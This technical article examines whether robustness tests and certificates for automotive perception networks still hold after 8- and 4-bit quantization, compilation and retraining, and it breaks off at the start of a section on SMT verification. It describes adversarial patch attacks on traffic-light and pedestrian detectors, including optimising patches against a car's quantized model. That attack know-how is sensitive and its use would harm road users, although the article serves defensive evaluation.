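# Whether robustness evidence for perception networks survives quantization, compilation and retraining

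## From a tested research model to the network in the car

Adversarial robustness is a neural network's ability to keep its output unchanged when someone makes small, deliberate changes to its input. In cars, it matters mainly for perception networks, which take camera images and return the class and position of vehicles, pedestrians, signs and lane markings. Researchers usually test or prove robustness on the network as it leaves training, when it uses 32-bit floating-point numbers (the full-precision model). Before the network runs in a car, engineers convert it to numbers of eight bits or fewer (the quantized network), and a compiler translates the result for the vehicle's chip (the deployed network). Later, an over-the-air update replaces the deployed network with a retrained version. Each of these steps can change the function the network computes, and a test or proof of robustness applies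 only to the function on which it was carried out.

### Adversarial perturbations and the evidence about them

An adversarial perturbation is a change δ to an image x that is too small for a person to notice but makes the network misclassify x + δ. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) observe in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that an attacker can usually construct one for an image that an ordinary classifier gets right. Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2022) state in *Quantization-aware Interval Bound Propagation for Training Certifiably Robust Quantized Neural Networks* that changing each pixel's value by a few per cent can fool most modern image classifiers.

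*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) begins with a linear model, where it is easiest to see why small input changes can have a large effect on the output. The model's score is a weighted sum of the inputs. If an attacker may change each input by at most ε, they shift the score most by changing every input by exactly ε in the direction of its weight's sign. The score then shifts by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Because an image has many inputs, changes that are individually invisible can add up to a large shift in the score.

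A robustness claim must therefore specify its perturbation set, the altered inputs it covers. This is usually every input within a distance ε of the original input x, where distance is either the largest change to any one coordinate (the L∞ norm) or the Euclidean length of the change (the L2 norm). The claim is that the margin, the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, is positive for every input in the set.

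The easiest evidence to obtain for such a claim is a failed attack. The tester runs a search, typically one that follows the network's gradient towards a wrong answer while staying inside the perturbation set, and counts the test images for which the search finds no wrong answer. That count depends as much on the search as on the network. Cohen and colleagues write that when a search finds no adversarial examples, the most one can say is that "a specific attack was unable to find any", and stronger attacks later broke many defences that had passed such tests. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) point out in *No Soundness in the Real World* that an attack search is evidence about the deployed network only if it runs on the deployed implementation.

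A certificate is the stronger claim that no input in the perturbation set changes the prediction. The program that issues certificates, called a verifier, is sound if it never certifies a false claim and complete if it certifies every true one. Many sound verifiers work layer by layer, computing for each neuron an interval that contains every value it can take over the perturbation set. They issue a certificate if the lower bound on the correct class's score exceeds the upper bound on every other class's score. The intervals are often wider than necessary, so these verifiers sometimes fail to certify a safe input. Complete verifiers avoid this by solving the exact problem with a constraint solver, but they are limited to smaller networks. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues put the limit of exact methods at networks of about 100,000 activations.

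A typical certificate covers an idealised network. Szász and colleagues point out that verifiers treat the network as a function over the real numbers, which no computer evaluates exactly. Floating-point rounding makes even the full-precision model depart slightly from that function, and the quantized network departs from it much more. Kushner, McCleeary and Brain (2026), in *Lazy Arithmetic using Systolic Arrays for Closing the Verification Gap*, add that verification is mostly done on ordinary computers and servers, and that guarantees break when engineers port the model to embedded hardware.

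Randomized smoothing reaches a certificate by statistics. Take any classifier f, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the image, run f on the noisy copy, and repeat many times with fresh noise. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f is most likely to return under this noise. Suppose f returns the leading class with probability at least p_A and any other class with probability at most p_B. Cohen and colleagues prove that g then gives the same answer for every perturbation whose Euclidean length is below

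R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01 the radius comes to about 1.16. For a sense of scale, a radius of 1.0 allows an attacker to change one pixel by the full 255 grey levels, or a thousand pixels by 8 each. Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the method estimates it from samples and the certificate carries a stated, small probability of error. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 49% at radius 0.5, with a classifier whose ordinary accuracy was 67%.

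This guarantee applies to g, so it does not cover a car that runs f once per camera frame. The theorem assumes nothing about f, so an engineer can also smooth a quantized network, but the probabilities then have to be estimated from samples of that network, since its p_A can differ from the original's. Computation time is the larger obstacle, because a perception network has to keep up with a camera. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) names the long computation for both prediction and certification as the method's main weakness.

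Lechner and colleagues use a notation that distinguishes these functions. The same trained weights define one function under real arithmetic, another under 32-bit floating point, and another under k-bit integers. The k-bit network is robust at x if it assigns every k-bit input less than ε away from x the same class as x. This definition has the same form as the usual one but applies to a different function and a different set of possible inputs.

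### From training to the road

Training a neural network, such as one that detects pedestrians in camera images, produces weights in 32-bit floating point. Robustness evidence normally comes from this stage. Quantization then rounds the weights, and usually the intermediate values as well, to a coarse grid of numbers.

The next step is compilation. TensorRT, NVIDIA's compiler and runtime for its processors, optimises the network's graph of operations and chooses an implementation for each layer. According to NVIDIA's *Working with Quantized Types*, these optimisations preserve the meaning of the quantization steps but may reorder floating-point operations, so the compiled network does not match the original bit for bit.

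Next, engineers connect the compiled network to software that resizes each image and converts its colours before the network runs, then turns the raw outputs into boxes around objects and discards duplicates. The vehicle's version of this software often differs from the one used in training. *SysNoise* (2023) measures the effect of such mismatches on more than 20 models by training each with one fixed set of tools and then swapping in others in common use. For ResNet-50, an image classifier with an ImageNet accuracy of 76.39%, changing the image decoder lowered accuracy by 0.98 percentage points on average. Changing the resizing method lowered it by 0.75 points on average and by up to 1.69, while conversion to 8-bit integers lowered it by only 0.06. All the mismatches together lowered it by 3.95 points. An object detector built on the same network lost 10.67 of its 37.36 points of mean average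 precision, the usual score for detection. A mismatch in whether the box calculation adds 1 to a coordinate difference accounted for 2.39 points by itself.

These are losses of plain accuracy under a combination that the experimenters chose to be severe, and a live camera feed may never pass through the JPEG decoders they compared. Two findings still bear on robustness evidence. Adversarial training, which uses attacked images to make a network robust to attacks, made the models more sensitive to most of these software mismatches. The 8-bit conversion lowered accuracy by 0.06 points alone but by 1.09 when added to other mismatches, so testing quantization in isolation can understate its effect. For certificates, the perturbation set is normally a region around the tensor that enters the network after resizing and colour conversion. If the vehicle resizes differently, the same camera frame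 yields a different tensor, which may fall outside the certified region.

A release combines the weights, number ranges, compiled program and surrounding code into one fixed build. Tesla's networks are already in 8-bit form when the company sends them to customers, according to WikiChip's *Inside Tesla's Neural Processor In The FSD Chip*, so the research model never reaches the car. Retraining repeats the process with new weights and new number ranges, and the new weights may lack robustness that the previous version had.

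### The arithmetic of quantization

The network is converted to low-bit integers so that the chip moves less data between memory and processing units and uses fewer resources for each multiplication. *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization* (2021) gives the rule of thumb that the resources needed for digital arithmetic grow between linearly and quadratically with the number of bits.

The standard scheme maps a real number x to an integer q and back:

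q = clamp(round(x/s) + z),  x ≈ s · (q − z).

The scale s is the width of one step on the grid. The zero point z is the integer that stands for the real number 0. The clamp operation moves any number outside the available range to the nearest end, however far away that is. For signed 8-bit integers, the range runs from −128 to 127. Rounding moves a number inside the range by at most s/2. In *Quantization and Training of Neural Networks for Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Inference*, Jacob, Kligys and colleagues (2017) require that 0 be represented exactly because networks pad the borders of images with zeros.

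A network layer mostly multiplies weights by activations (the values that arrive from the layer before) and adds up the products. Jacob and colleagues substitute the mapping into this sum and collect the scales outside it:

q_out = z_out + M · Σ (q_w − z_w)(q_a − z_a),  with M = s_w · s_a / s_out.

Here w marks the weights, a the incoming activations and out the result. Everything under the summation sign is an integer. A product of two unsigned 8-bit numbers can reach 65,025, so the hardware adds the products in a 32-bit accumulator. The bias, a constant that each neuron adds to its sum, also stays at 32 bits, with scale s_w · s_a to match the accumulator. Jacob and colleagues keep it precise because one bias enters many outputs, and an error in it would shift them all in the same direction. The chip then multiplies the total by M, which it can do with an integer multiplication and a bit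 shift. It rounds the result and reduces it to 8 bits for the next layer. The summation is exact as long as the accumulator does not overflow. Errors arise when the weights are quantized beforehand and when each layer's output is quantized afterward.

Production hardware follows the same steps with its own bit widths. Tesla's driving computer, which Bannon, Venkataramanan and colleagues presented at the Hot Chips conference in 2019, adds the products of 8-bit numbers in a 30-bit accumulator. A separate unit multiplies the total by a 12-bit scale, adds an offset, shifts and rounds, and saturates the output to 8 bits. In the software scheme of Jacob and colleagues, the corresponding multiplier has at least 30 bits of relative accuracy when stored as a 32-bit integer. Two chips can therefore run the same INT8 network but round a value near the boundary between two quantization steps differently.

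Weight scales can be calculated directly because the weights are known. NVIDIA's *Introduction to Quantization* sets z = 0 and divides the largest absolute value by 2^(b−1) − 1 for b bits, which is 127 for eight bits and 7 for four. Activations depend on the image, so engineers usually calibrate their scales by running the network on sample images, recording how large the values in each layer become, and deriving a scale from the record. In NVIDIA's experience, about 500 images suffice for ImageNet classifiers. A wide range makes every step coarser and a narrow one cuts off large values, and TensorRT has offered several calibration methods that balance these effects differently. Even the order of the calibration images can alter the scales slightly. One full-precision model therefore has many possible quantized networks, and a claim about "the quantized version" needs to specify the scales.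 Calibration uses ordinary images, so the perturbed images that a robustness claim covers normally have no influence on the ranges.

All this describes post-training quantization, which converts a finished model. *Edge AI for Automotive Vulnerable Road User Safety* (2026), which studies a detector for pedestrians and other unprotected road users, reports that this takes minutes, while retraining takes days. Post-training quantization can reduce accuracy, however, and Jacob and colleagues identify two common causes. The weights of one output channel may be more than 100 times larger than those of another that shares its scale, or a single outlying weight may widen the grid spacing for all the rest.

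Quantization-aware training builds the rounding into training instead. In the forward pass the network computes with rounded weights and activations, as it will on the vehicle's chip. The stored weights stay in floating point so that the optimiser can make small changes to them. Rounding has no useful gradient, so the most common method leaves it out of the backward pass. The weights settle at values where rounding raises the training loss only slightly. This protects accuracy on the training images but gives little assurance about perturbed ones unless the engineers add attacked images or bounds to the loss. Any certificate proved beforehand applies to the original weights. Post-training quantization moves each unclipped weight by at most half a step, whereas quantization-aware training can move the weights much further.

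### A certificate that fails at four bits

A model with two inputs is enough to show the effect. Let its margin be

m(x) = 0.46·x₁ − 0.34·x₂ + 0.04,

and take the input x = (1, 1), with a perturbation of at most ε = 0.1 per coordinate. The clean margin is 0.46 − 0.34 + 0.04 = 0.16. The worst perturbation lowers x₁ to 0.9 and raises x₂ to 1.1, which costs 0.1 · (0.46 + 0.34) = 0.08. A margin of 0.08 remains. Because the model is linear, no other point in the perturbation set does worse, so the input is certified.

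Quantization now stores the weights as 4-bit integers. The two weights belong to a larger tensor whose largest weight is 1.4, so the scale is 1.4/7 = 0.2. Dividing 0.46 by 0.2 gives 2.3, which rounds to 2 and represents 0.4. Dividing −0.34 by 0.2 gives −1.7, which rounds to −2 and represents −0.4. The inputs and the bias keep their precision, much as in TensorRT's 4-bit integer mode, which quantizes only weights.

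| | Full-precision model | 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 0.46 and −0.34 | 0.4 and −0.4 |
| Clean margin at (1, 1) | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Worst margin, at (0.9, 1.1) | 0.08 | −0.04 |
| Largest ε without a change of class | 0.2 | 0.05 |

The quantized model still classifies (1, 1) correctly but gives the wrong answer at (0.9, 1.1). The full-precision model's valid certificate therefore doesn't hold for the network that runs. The absolute weights add up to 0.8 in both models, so quantization doesn't let an attacker shift the output further with the same perturbation. The clean margin shrank because both rounding errors happened to lower it by 0.06.

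An accuracy test would not detect this, because it checks only the sign of the margin at the clean input, and that sign did not change.

Rounding can also increase the margin. If the two weights had a scale of their own, 0.46/7 or about 0.066, they would become 0.46 and about −0.329, and the worst margin would rise from 0.08 to about 0.093. The certificate failed here because the outlying weight of 1.4 made the shared scale too coarse. With eight bits, the certificate would have held even with the outlier present. The scale would be about 0.011, each weight would move by at most half of that, and the margin could change by no more than about 0.012 over the whole perturbation set. This calculation is less reassuring for a deep network, which rounds activations as well as weights and passes the errors of every layer on to the next. Four bits is relevant in practice too, since NVIDIA (2025)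 lists deployment with 4-bit computation, though in floating-point form, among the features of DRIVE AGX Thor, its current computer for automated vehicles.

Real networks show a similar gap between accuracy and robustness. *Recti-Q* (2026) reports that networks keep high accuracy on clean images after post-training quantization but lose disproportionately more accuracy on corrupted images and images in an unfamiliar style. Those changes were not designed to deceive the network, so the finding supports the pattern but does not measure adversarial robustness. Kushner and colleagues examined image classifiers trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, and describe quantization errors as rare, hard to predict and significant where they occur. They note that a small numerical shift can change the class of an input near a decision boundary and void a formal guarantee. Their paper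 is a short account of work in progress and does not report how often this happens.

The most direct evidence comes from Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner (2020), who found that networks a verifier had proved robust before quantization became vulnerable to attack after it. Lechner and colleagues start from this result and conclude that a guarantee for the quantized network requires certifying that network itself.

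## Measuring the robustness of quantized networks by attack

The most direct way to measure how quantization affects robustness is to attack the network before and after conversion and compare the results. Li, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization on Adversarial Robustness*, list some comparisons in which robustness falls as the bit width shrinks and others in which it rises. These results conflict partly because rounding can make an attack fail without making the network safer.

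### How rounding acts on a perturbation

Suppose a layer rounds its activations to multiples of 0.1, so an activation of 0.23 becomes 0.2. If an attacker raises the activation by 0.01, to 0.24, it still rounds to 0.2 and the attack has no effect. Raising it by 0.03, to 0.26, makes it round to 0.3, so rounding enlarges the change from 0.03 to 0.1.

On average, these two effects can cancel out. If activations are spread evenly between the rounding boundaries, a change d smaller than the step s crosses a boundary with probability d/s, and the output then moves by s. The mean change is (d/s) · s = d, the same as without rounding. The next layer sums many activations, so much of the attacker's effect can survive even though most individual changes vanish.

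Real activations are not evenly spread, and Lin, Gan and Han (2019), in *Defensive Quantization*, measured whether rounding shrinks or enlarges a perturbation. They took 128 images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and passed them and their attacked versions through an image classifier. After the first layer, they computed the distance between the clean and attacked activations, divided by the size of the clean ones. Rounding to 3 bits reduced this distance when the perturbation was small, but increased it once ε exceeded about 3 of the 255 brightness levels.

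A perturbation that is small in the image may grow large by the time it reaches a deep layer. A layer's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch the distance between two inputs, and the network's constant is at most the product of its layers' constants. If each layer can stretch a distance by a factor of 1.5, ten layers can stretch it by a factor of up to about 58. Lin and colleagues found that the distance between clean and attacked activations grew from layer to layer, and grew more when the network used fewer bits. They call this error amplification and consider it the main reason quantized networks were easier to fool in their tests.

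Rounding the weights adds an error even without an attacker. *A Layer-wise Adversarial-aware Quantization Optimization for Improving Robustness* (2021) measures this error by the largest output that the weight error ΔW can produce from an input of length 1. Later layers can amplify this error too, and it can reduce the margin before any attack begins, as in the two-input example above.

As Lin and colleagues reduced the bit width of activations, accuracy under attack fell well before accuracy on clean images did. With 5-bit activations, clean accuracy was 94.7%, against 94.8% at full precision, but accuracy under attack fell from 39.3% to 30.2%. At 4 bits, clean accuracy was 93.9% and accuracy under attack was 19.0%. They did not test 8 bits in this comparison. The attack was the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a single-step method that computes the gradient of the loss and moves every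 pixel by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign.

Their remedy was a training penalty that keeps each layer's Lipschitz constant near 1. With it, a 5-bit network reached 51.8% accuracy under FGSM, slightly above the 49.1% of a full-precision network trained with the same penalty. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a much stronger attack that repeats small gradient steps, removed nearly all of the benefit. At the same ε, a 1-bit network with the penalty had 4% accuracy under PGD, compared with 1% for an ordinary full-precision network.

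### Gradient masking

A rounding function is flat except at its jumps, where its slope is undefined, so the exact gradient of a network with rounded activations is zero almost everywhere. FGSM then has no direction to follow and returns the original image. A tester may count this as a survived attack, but it gives no evidence of whether the network misclassifies any image within ε of the original. When adversarial examples exist but a network's gradients are useless for finding them, the problem is called gradient masking.

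In an early study, *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks*, Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre (2019) trained classifiers with weights and activations of 1 to 4 bits and ran five attacks on each. The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 images that the networks still classified correctly.

| Attack | Full precision | 1 bit | 2 bits | 4 bits |
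|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89 | 79 | 87 | 88 |
| FGSM (one gradient step) | 12 | 66 | 19 | 18 |
| BIM (repeated gradient steps) | 7 | 66 | 6 | 6 |
| Carlini-Wagner (gradient search for the shortest perturbation) | 3 | 11 | 6 | 5 |
| SPSA (no gradients) | 0 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| ZOO (no gradients) | 0 | 56 | 83 | 73 |

With the same per-pixel limit as BIM, SPSA reduced the 1-bit network's accuracy to 16%, although the network looks far more robust than the original when judged by FGSM and BIM alone. The Carlini-Wagner result is less comparable, because that attack has no fixed per-pixel limit and its successful perturbations changed some pixels by 0.08 on average, against 0.03 for BIM. BIM also did no better than FGSM against the 1-bit network, which is a further warning because repeated steps should normally beat a single one.

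ZOO failed for a related reason. It estimates the slope for one pixel at a time by comparing the network's output slightly above and slightly below the pixel's current value. The estimate is zero if both probes fall on the same rounding step, and very large if they fall on either side of a jump. When Bernhard and colleagues quantized only the weights, ZOO succeeded on every image and the other attacks worked about as well as on the full-precision model, which suggests that rounding the activations was the cause.

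### Attacking through the rounding

The usual repair is the straight-through gradient. In the code of the attack, the tester replaces each rounding operation Q(x) by

y = x + stop_gradient[Q(x) − x].

The forward pass still yields Q(x). The backward pass treats the bracket as a constant, so the slope is 1 and the gradient flows as if there were no rounding. Quantization-aware training uses the same method. However, the gradient belongs to a smoother function than the one under attack, and it can point the wrong way. Bernhard and colleagues already used straight-through gradients in their gradient attacks, and BIM still left the 1-bit network at 66%.

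A tester can also attack a network without using gradients. SPSA changes all pixels at once in random directions and estimates a useful direction from the resulting scores, so it is less likely than ZOO to get stuck where the scores do not change. It needs many runs of the network and may stop too early. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, SPSA left the 1-bit network with 40% accuracy. We cannot tell from that figure alone whether the remaining images were safe or the search was too weak.

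A tester can avoid the rounding with a transfer attack, which means computing adversarial images on the full-precision model and feeding them to the quantized one. Success proves that the quantized network is vulnerable, but failure is little evidence that it is robust, because the images may simply transfer poorly, and someone who attacks the quantized network directly doesn't need them to transfer. Bernhard and colleagues found that images made with FGSM, BIM and SPSA transferred poorly between full-precision networks and networks quantized to 1 to 4 bits, and also between networks with different low bit widths. The input gradients of these networks were almost perpendicular to one another.

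Transfer attacks, which use images made on a separate model, are more useful as a check for masking. An attacker who can see the whole network can do anything an outsider can, so a direct attack should reduce accuracy at least as much as a transfer attack. Lin and colleagues re-examined a 2-bit defence that squeezes activations through a tanh function before rounding. It kept 71.0% accuracy under a direct attack but only 61.6% under a transfer attack, so the higher figure is an artefact of masking. A 2-bit network with ordinary clipped activations kept 48.9% under the direct attack and 59.4% under transfer, somewhat below the full-precision network's 50.5% and 65.6%. All three networks had been adversarially trained.

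### Eight bits, four bits and the effect of training

Li and colleagues separated the effect of rounding from the effect of the training around it. They took ResNet-20, a small image classifier, and converted it for CIFAR-10 in several ways, starting either from ordinary weights or from weights hardened by adversarial training. They then attacked each result with PGD at ε = 8/255. These are the percentages of attacked images that the networks classified correctly:

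| Starting weights and conversion | 4 bits | 8 bits | 32 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, post-training quantization | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Hardened, post-training quantization | 47.84 | 46.58 | 46.43 |
| Hardened, quantization-aware training on clean images | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Hardened, quantization-aware training on attacked images | 48.48 | 47.36 | 46.34 |

Post-training quantization preserved a hardened network's robustness at 8 bits and even at 4, but quantization-aware training on clean images destroyed it. The extra training, not the rounding, caused this loss, since the same training at full 32-bit precision also left 0.00% accuracy under attack. Clean accuracy rose from about 77% to 90%, so an engineer who switches to quantization-aware training to recover lost accuracy would see an improvement on ordinary tests. Adding attacked images to the training prevented the loss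 of robustness but required seven extra backward passes per training step.

Li and colleagues write that robustness falls as bit width decreases after post-training quantization of a hardened network, but their figures show a slight rise, from 46.43% to 47.84%. A difference this small could come from chance or from mild masking, so it is not evidence of either a rise or a fall. At 2 bits, most of their networks failed to train.

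The results differ under very weak attacks. At ε = 1/255, reducing the activations of an ordinary network to 2 bits raised its accuracy under PGD by 33 percentage points, while reducing the weights to 2 bits raised it by 7. Either absorption of small perturbations or masking would produce this pattern, since both act mainly through the activations. The gain disappeared at ε = 8/255, where networks without adversarial training had almost no accuracy at any bit width.

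One later result is hard to reconcile with these. Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique (2025), in *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses*, report that a network with ordinary quantization-aware training kept 52.6% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD at ε = 0.03, which is close to 8/255. Their full-precision network kept 3.2% and their post-training quantized network 8.3%. Rounding alone is unlikely to explain the gap, because the post-training network has rounding too. Masked gradients are a likelier explanation, and Guesmi and colleagues attribute the weakness of pixel attacks on low-bit networks to distorted gradients. Their attack may also have been weak, since it lowered accuracy by less than 4 points on a hardened full-precision network, whereas the PGD attack of Li and colleagues lowered it by about 30. A gradient-free attack on the network with quantization-aware training would help show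 whether it is actually robust.

The same doubt applies to *On Adversarial Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks Against Direct Attacks*, which concludes that quantization makes models resilient to the generation of adversarial examples and so offers some robustness. Gradient masking can also make adversarial examples difficult to generate.

Most of the disagreement therefore has identifiable causes. Studies that report a benefit from low precision tend to use small perturbations or attacks that depend on informative gradients. In Li and colleagues' experiments, robustness collapsed completely because the networks were retrained on clean images. Lin and colleagues' FGSM results indicate that bit width itself matters at 5 bits and below, but their networks had no adversarial training and lost nearly all their accuracy under PGD anyway. The available measurement of 8-bit post-training quantization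 on a hardened classifier shows no loss of robustness, but it covers only one small network and average accuracy, so individual images may still have become vulnerable.

### Adversarial patches across bit widths

A patch attack can change the pixels in a small region of the image by any amount but leaves the rest alone, unlike an attack that makes a small change to every pixel. An attacker could print such a patch and stick it on a sign. A strong patch moves activations by many rounding steps, so rounding is unlikely to absorb it.

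Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique have studied adversarial patches on quantized classifiers. They make a patch on a full-precision model, paste it into test images and record its success rate on quantized versions of the model. The first four rows of the table below come from *TriQDef* (Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique, 2026) and use patches of 6 by 6 pixels on CIFAR-10 images, about 3.5% of the area. The last row, on ImageNet, comes from *Exploring the Robustness and Transferability of Patch-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique, 2024). LAVAN and GAP are two established methods of making patches. All the quantized networks in the table went through quantization-aware training.

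| Classifier and patch | 32 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-56, LAVAN | 86% | 83% | 76% | 73% |
| ResNet-56, GAP | 84% | 57% | 54% | 48% |
| VGG-19, LAVAN | 89% | 86% | 80% | 77% |
| VGG-19, GAP | 96% | 60% | 49% | 41% |
| Inception-v3 on ImageNet, LAVAN | 89% | 60% | 55% | 51% |

The papers emphasise that attack success rates stay above 70% even at 2 bits, which holds for LAVAN on CIFAR-10. But the success rate of GAP patches fell by 27 to 36 points on these CIFAR-10 networks at 8 bits, and LAVAN's fell by 29 points on Inception-v3. Retraining may explain part of the drop, but it cannot explain all of it, because success rates also fell by about 25 to 30 points on two vision transformers, Swin-S and DeiT-B, after 8-bit post-training quantization, which involves no retraining. In each row with a large drop, most of it happened between 32 and 8 bits, and going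 from 8 to 4 bits reduced the success rate much less.

These rates are a lower bound on the danger, because the attacker had optimised the patches for a different network. Someone who extracts the quantized model from a car, or can query it, could optimise the patch on that model. The patches were also fairly tolerant of placement. On the 8-bit ResNet-56, either moving a LAVAN patch by 18 pixels in each direction or rotating it by 30 degrees lowered its success from 83% to 81%. A patch made on ResNet-20 still succeeded on 75% of images against an 8-bit VGG-19, which has a different design.

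It is less certain why patches survive. In the 2024 paper, Guesmi and colleagues point to the gradients of the full-precision and 8-bit networks, which had a cosine similarity of 0.28 for patches and a lower one for pixel attacks. In 2026, Guesmi and colleagues measured a cosine similarity of only about 0.05 between full-precision and low-bit networks and argued instead that the gradients share edges and textures. Several tables recur across the papers, so the papers are one line of evidence from one group and do not replicate each other.

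Training on patches helps less when the patch differs from those in training. After such training, an 8-by-8 patch succeeded on 41% of images against a network with quantization-aware training, but a patch prepared at 4 bits, a bit width not used in training, succeeded on 71%. Guesmi and colleagues' 2025 defence switches the bit width at random during training and adds noise to the gradients. They report that, at 8 bits, familiar LAVAN patches succeeded 24% of the time and unfamiliar ones 27%. The noise is meant to disrupt the attacker's optimisation, which is a reason to test this defence with gradient-free attacks. The paper's tables are also inconsistent about the effect of bit width. At fewer bits, patches succeed less often in the main results but more often in the comparison of the defence's components.

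### From classifiers to detectors, and from files to printed patches

All of these percentages describe classifiers that give one label to a whole image. A detector returns a box for each object whose score exceeds a threshold, so an attack can succeed in more ways. *Fool the Stoplight* (2025) tested patches on traffic-light detectors from the YOLO family, which finds and classifies objects in one pass. On one dataset, the patches changed the detected state of the light without causing false detections of new objects. On two others, the detectors missed some lights and reported nonexistent lights on the patch. A patch meant to make detectors label a red arrow as green also changed the labels of other green arrows.

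Rounding can also make a detector miss an object by pushing its score below the detection threshold. Suppose the detector discards boxes that score below 0.30, and a patch lowers a pedestrian's score to 0.32. The full-precision model still reports the pedestrian. If quantization lowers the score by another 0.03, the detector discards the box, even though the correct class still scores highest. An evaluation that only counts wrong labels would miss this.

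Printed patches lose further effectiveness because of ink, lighting, distance and the camera. In an example from *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026), a physical patch 160 pixels wide changed a YOLO detector's top prediction from bicycle to motorbike, with a confidence of 0.36. A digital patch of 60 pixels changed a boat to a cat with a confidence of 0.92. These are single images of different objects, so they illustrate the gap but don't measure it. Guesmi and colleagues pasted their patches into image files, so their results don't establish how often a printed patch would work on a quantized network in traffic.

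### What a sound test of a quantized detector must contain

The test has to use the deployed network, or a simulator that reproduces its integer arithmetic exactly, together with the vehicle's own image resizing, score threshold and box merging. The tester runs the full-precision detector on the same images for comparison. If quantization involved retraining, the tester also needs a third network that went through the same retraining at 32 bits. Without it, the tester can't distinguish damage caused by rounding from damage caused by retraining, as the results of Li and colleagues show.

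The evaluation should run several attacks on each image and count the image as a failure if any of them succeeds. The attacks should include at least a many-step attack with straight-through gradients and random starting points, a gradient-free attack, and a transfer attack from the full-precision detector. The gradient-free attack needs probes large enough to cross rounding boundaries. The attack in *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* is a suitable gradient-free attack because it uses only the detector's scores and adjusts the patch's position, texture and size within a fixed number of queries.

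Before trusting a high score, the tester checks for gradient masking. An iterative attack should succeed at least as often as a single-step attack, a direct attack should succeed at least as often as a transfer attack, and accuracy should approach zero as ε becomes very large. If any of these checks fails, the attack needs repair and the score is not evidence of robustness.

Patches need a separate test, in which the tester optimises them on the quantized detector and varies their size, position and angle. The tester must then capture printed patches with the vehicle's camera at realistic distances and in different light. For both digital and printed patches, the tester counts wrong classes, missed objects, detections of nonexistent objects and displaced bounding boxes separately, because a missed pedestrian and a mislabelled bicycle have different consequences.

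The test report states the bit widths of weights and activations, the scales, the perturbation set, and the number of steps and queries. A result at 8 bits does not apply to a later 4-bit build, and even provable robustness does not rise or fall steadily with bit width. A test of the full-precision model cannot replace a test of the quantized network, because an attacker can plant behaviour that appears only after quantization.

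## Proving the robustness of the quantized network itself

Attacks cannot prove that a quantized network is robust. Testing every image in the perturbation set could in principle prove it, because the network accepts only finitely many inputs, but in practice there are far too many images to test. If an attacker can change each of the 784 pixels of a small greyscale image by at most one brightness level, the set contains 3^784 images, a number with 375 digits. Exact verifiers avoid this enumeration by writing the network's integer arithmetic as constraints and passing them to a general-purpose solver.

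### From integer arithmetic to a formula

*How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner) introduced the first complete verifier for networks with several bits per number. The verifier uses satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), a family of methods for deciding whether any assignment of values makes a formula true. The variables are bit-vectors, which are fixed-length strings of bits, and the formula uses processor operations such as integer addition, multiplication, comparison and bit shifts.

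A single neuron with two inputs shows how this works. Suppose every number has two fractional bits, so that a stored integer n represents n/4. The neuron has weights 0.75 and −0.5 and a bias of 0.25, stored as 3, −2 and 1, and its output cannot leave the range from 0 to 3, stored as 0 to 12. For stored inputs x₁ and x₂, the constraints are:

s = 3·x₁ − 2·x₂

t = 1 + (s ≫ 2)

y = min(max(t, 0), 12)

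The operation ≫ 2 shifts s right by two bits, which divides it by 4 and drops the remainder. For the stored input (6, 3), s is 12, t is 4 and the output y is 4, which represents 1.0.

If an attacker can change each stored input by at most 1, x₁ lies between 5 and 7 and x₂ between 2 and 4. The claim to verify is that the output stays above 0.5, which means that y is at least 3. The verifier adds the opposite, y ≤ 2, and the solver searches for values that satisfy all the constraints together. It finds x₁ = 5 and x₂ = 4, where s is 7, the shift leaves 1, and y is 2, so the claim is false. The claim would be true in real arithmetic, where the lowest output over the same range of inputs is 0.6875, so a verifier that ignored rounding would have wrongly certified this neuron.

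The formula for a whole classifier contains these constraints for every neuron. It also contains the negation of the robustness claim, which is that some image within ε of the original gives another class a higher score than the correct one. Any solution the solver finds is an adversarial image, which a tester can confirm by running the network on it. If the solver proves that the formula has no solution, the proof is a certificate of robustness. If the solver runs out of time or memory, it remains unknown whether the network is robust around that image.

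Bit-vector solvers typically translate each operation into a circuit of logic gates, so wider variables slow the search. The product of two B-bit numbers needs up to 2B bits, and adding k products needs about log₂ k more. For 8-bit numbers and 784 inputs, that comes to 26 bits. Giacobbe and colleagues make the variables wide enough to rule out overflow.

The order in which the products are added also affects the solver's speed, though not the result. A chip adds them one after another. With this sequential order, Boolector, an SMT solver, took a median of 3 hours 25 minutes per image at 6 bits, and it failed to finish any image at 7 bits or more within 16 hours. When Giacobbe and colleagues repeatedly split each sum into halves, the median at 6 bits fell to 18 minutes. Three other solvers could not handle 6 bits with either order.

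### Certificates that fail after quantization

Giacobbe and colleagues tested a classifier for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The network has 784 inputs, hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons, and 10 outputs. They quantized it after training to between 6 and 10 bits, and allowed changes of one or two brightness levels per pixel. For comparison, they ran Reluplex, a verifier for real-valued networks, on the original network. Every method produced a result for 244 of the 300 test images, and the percentages in the table refer to those images.

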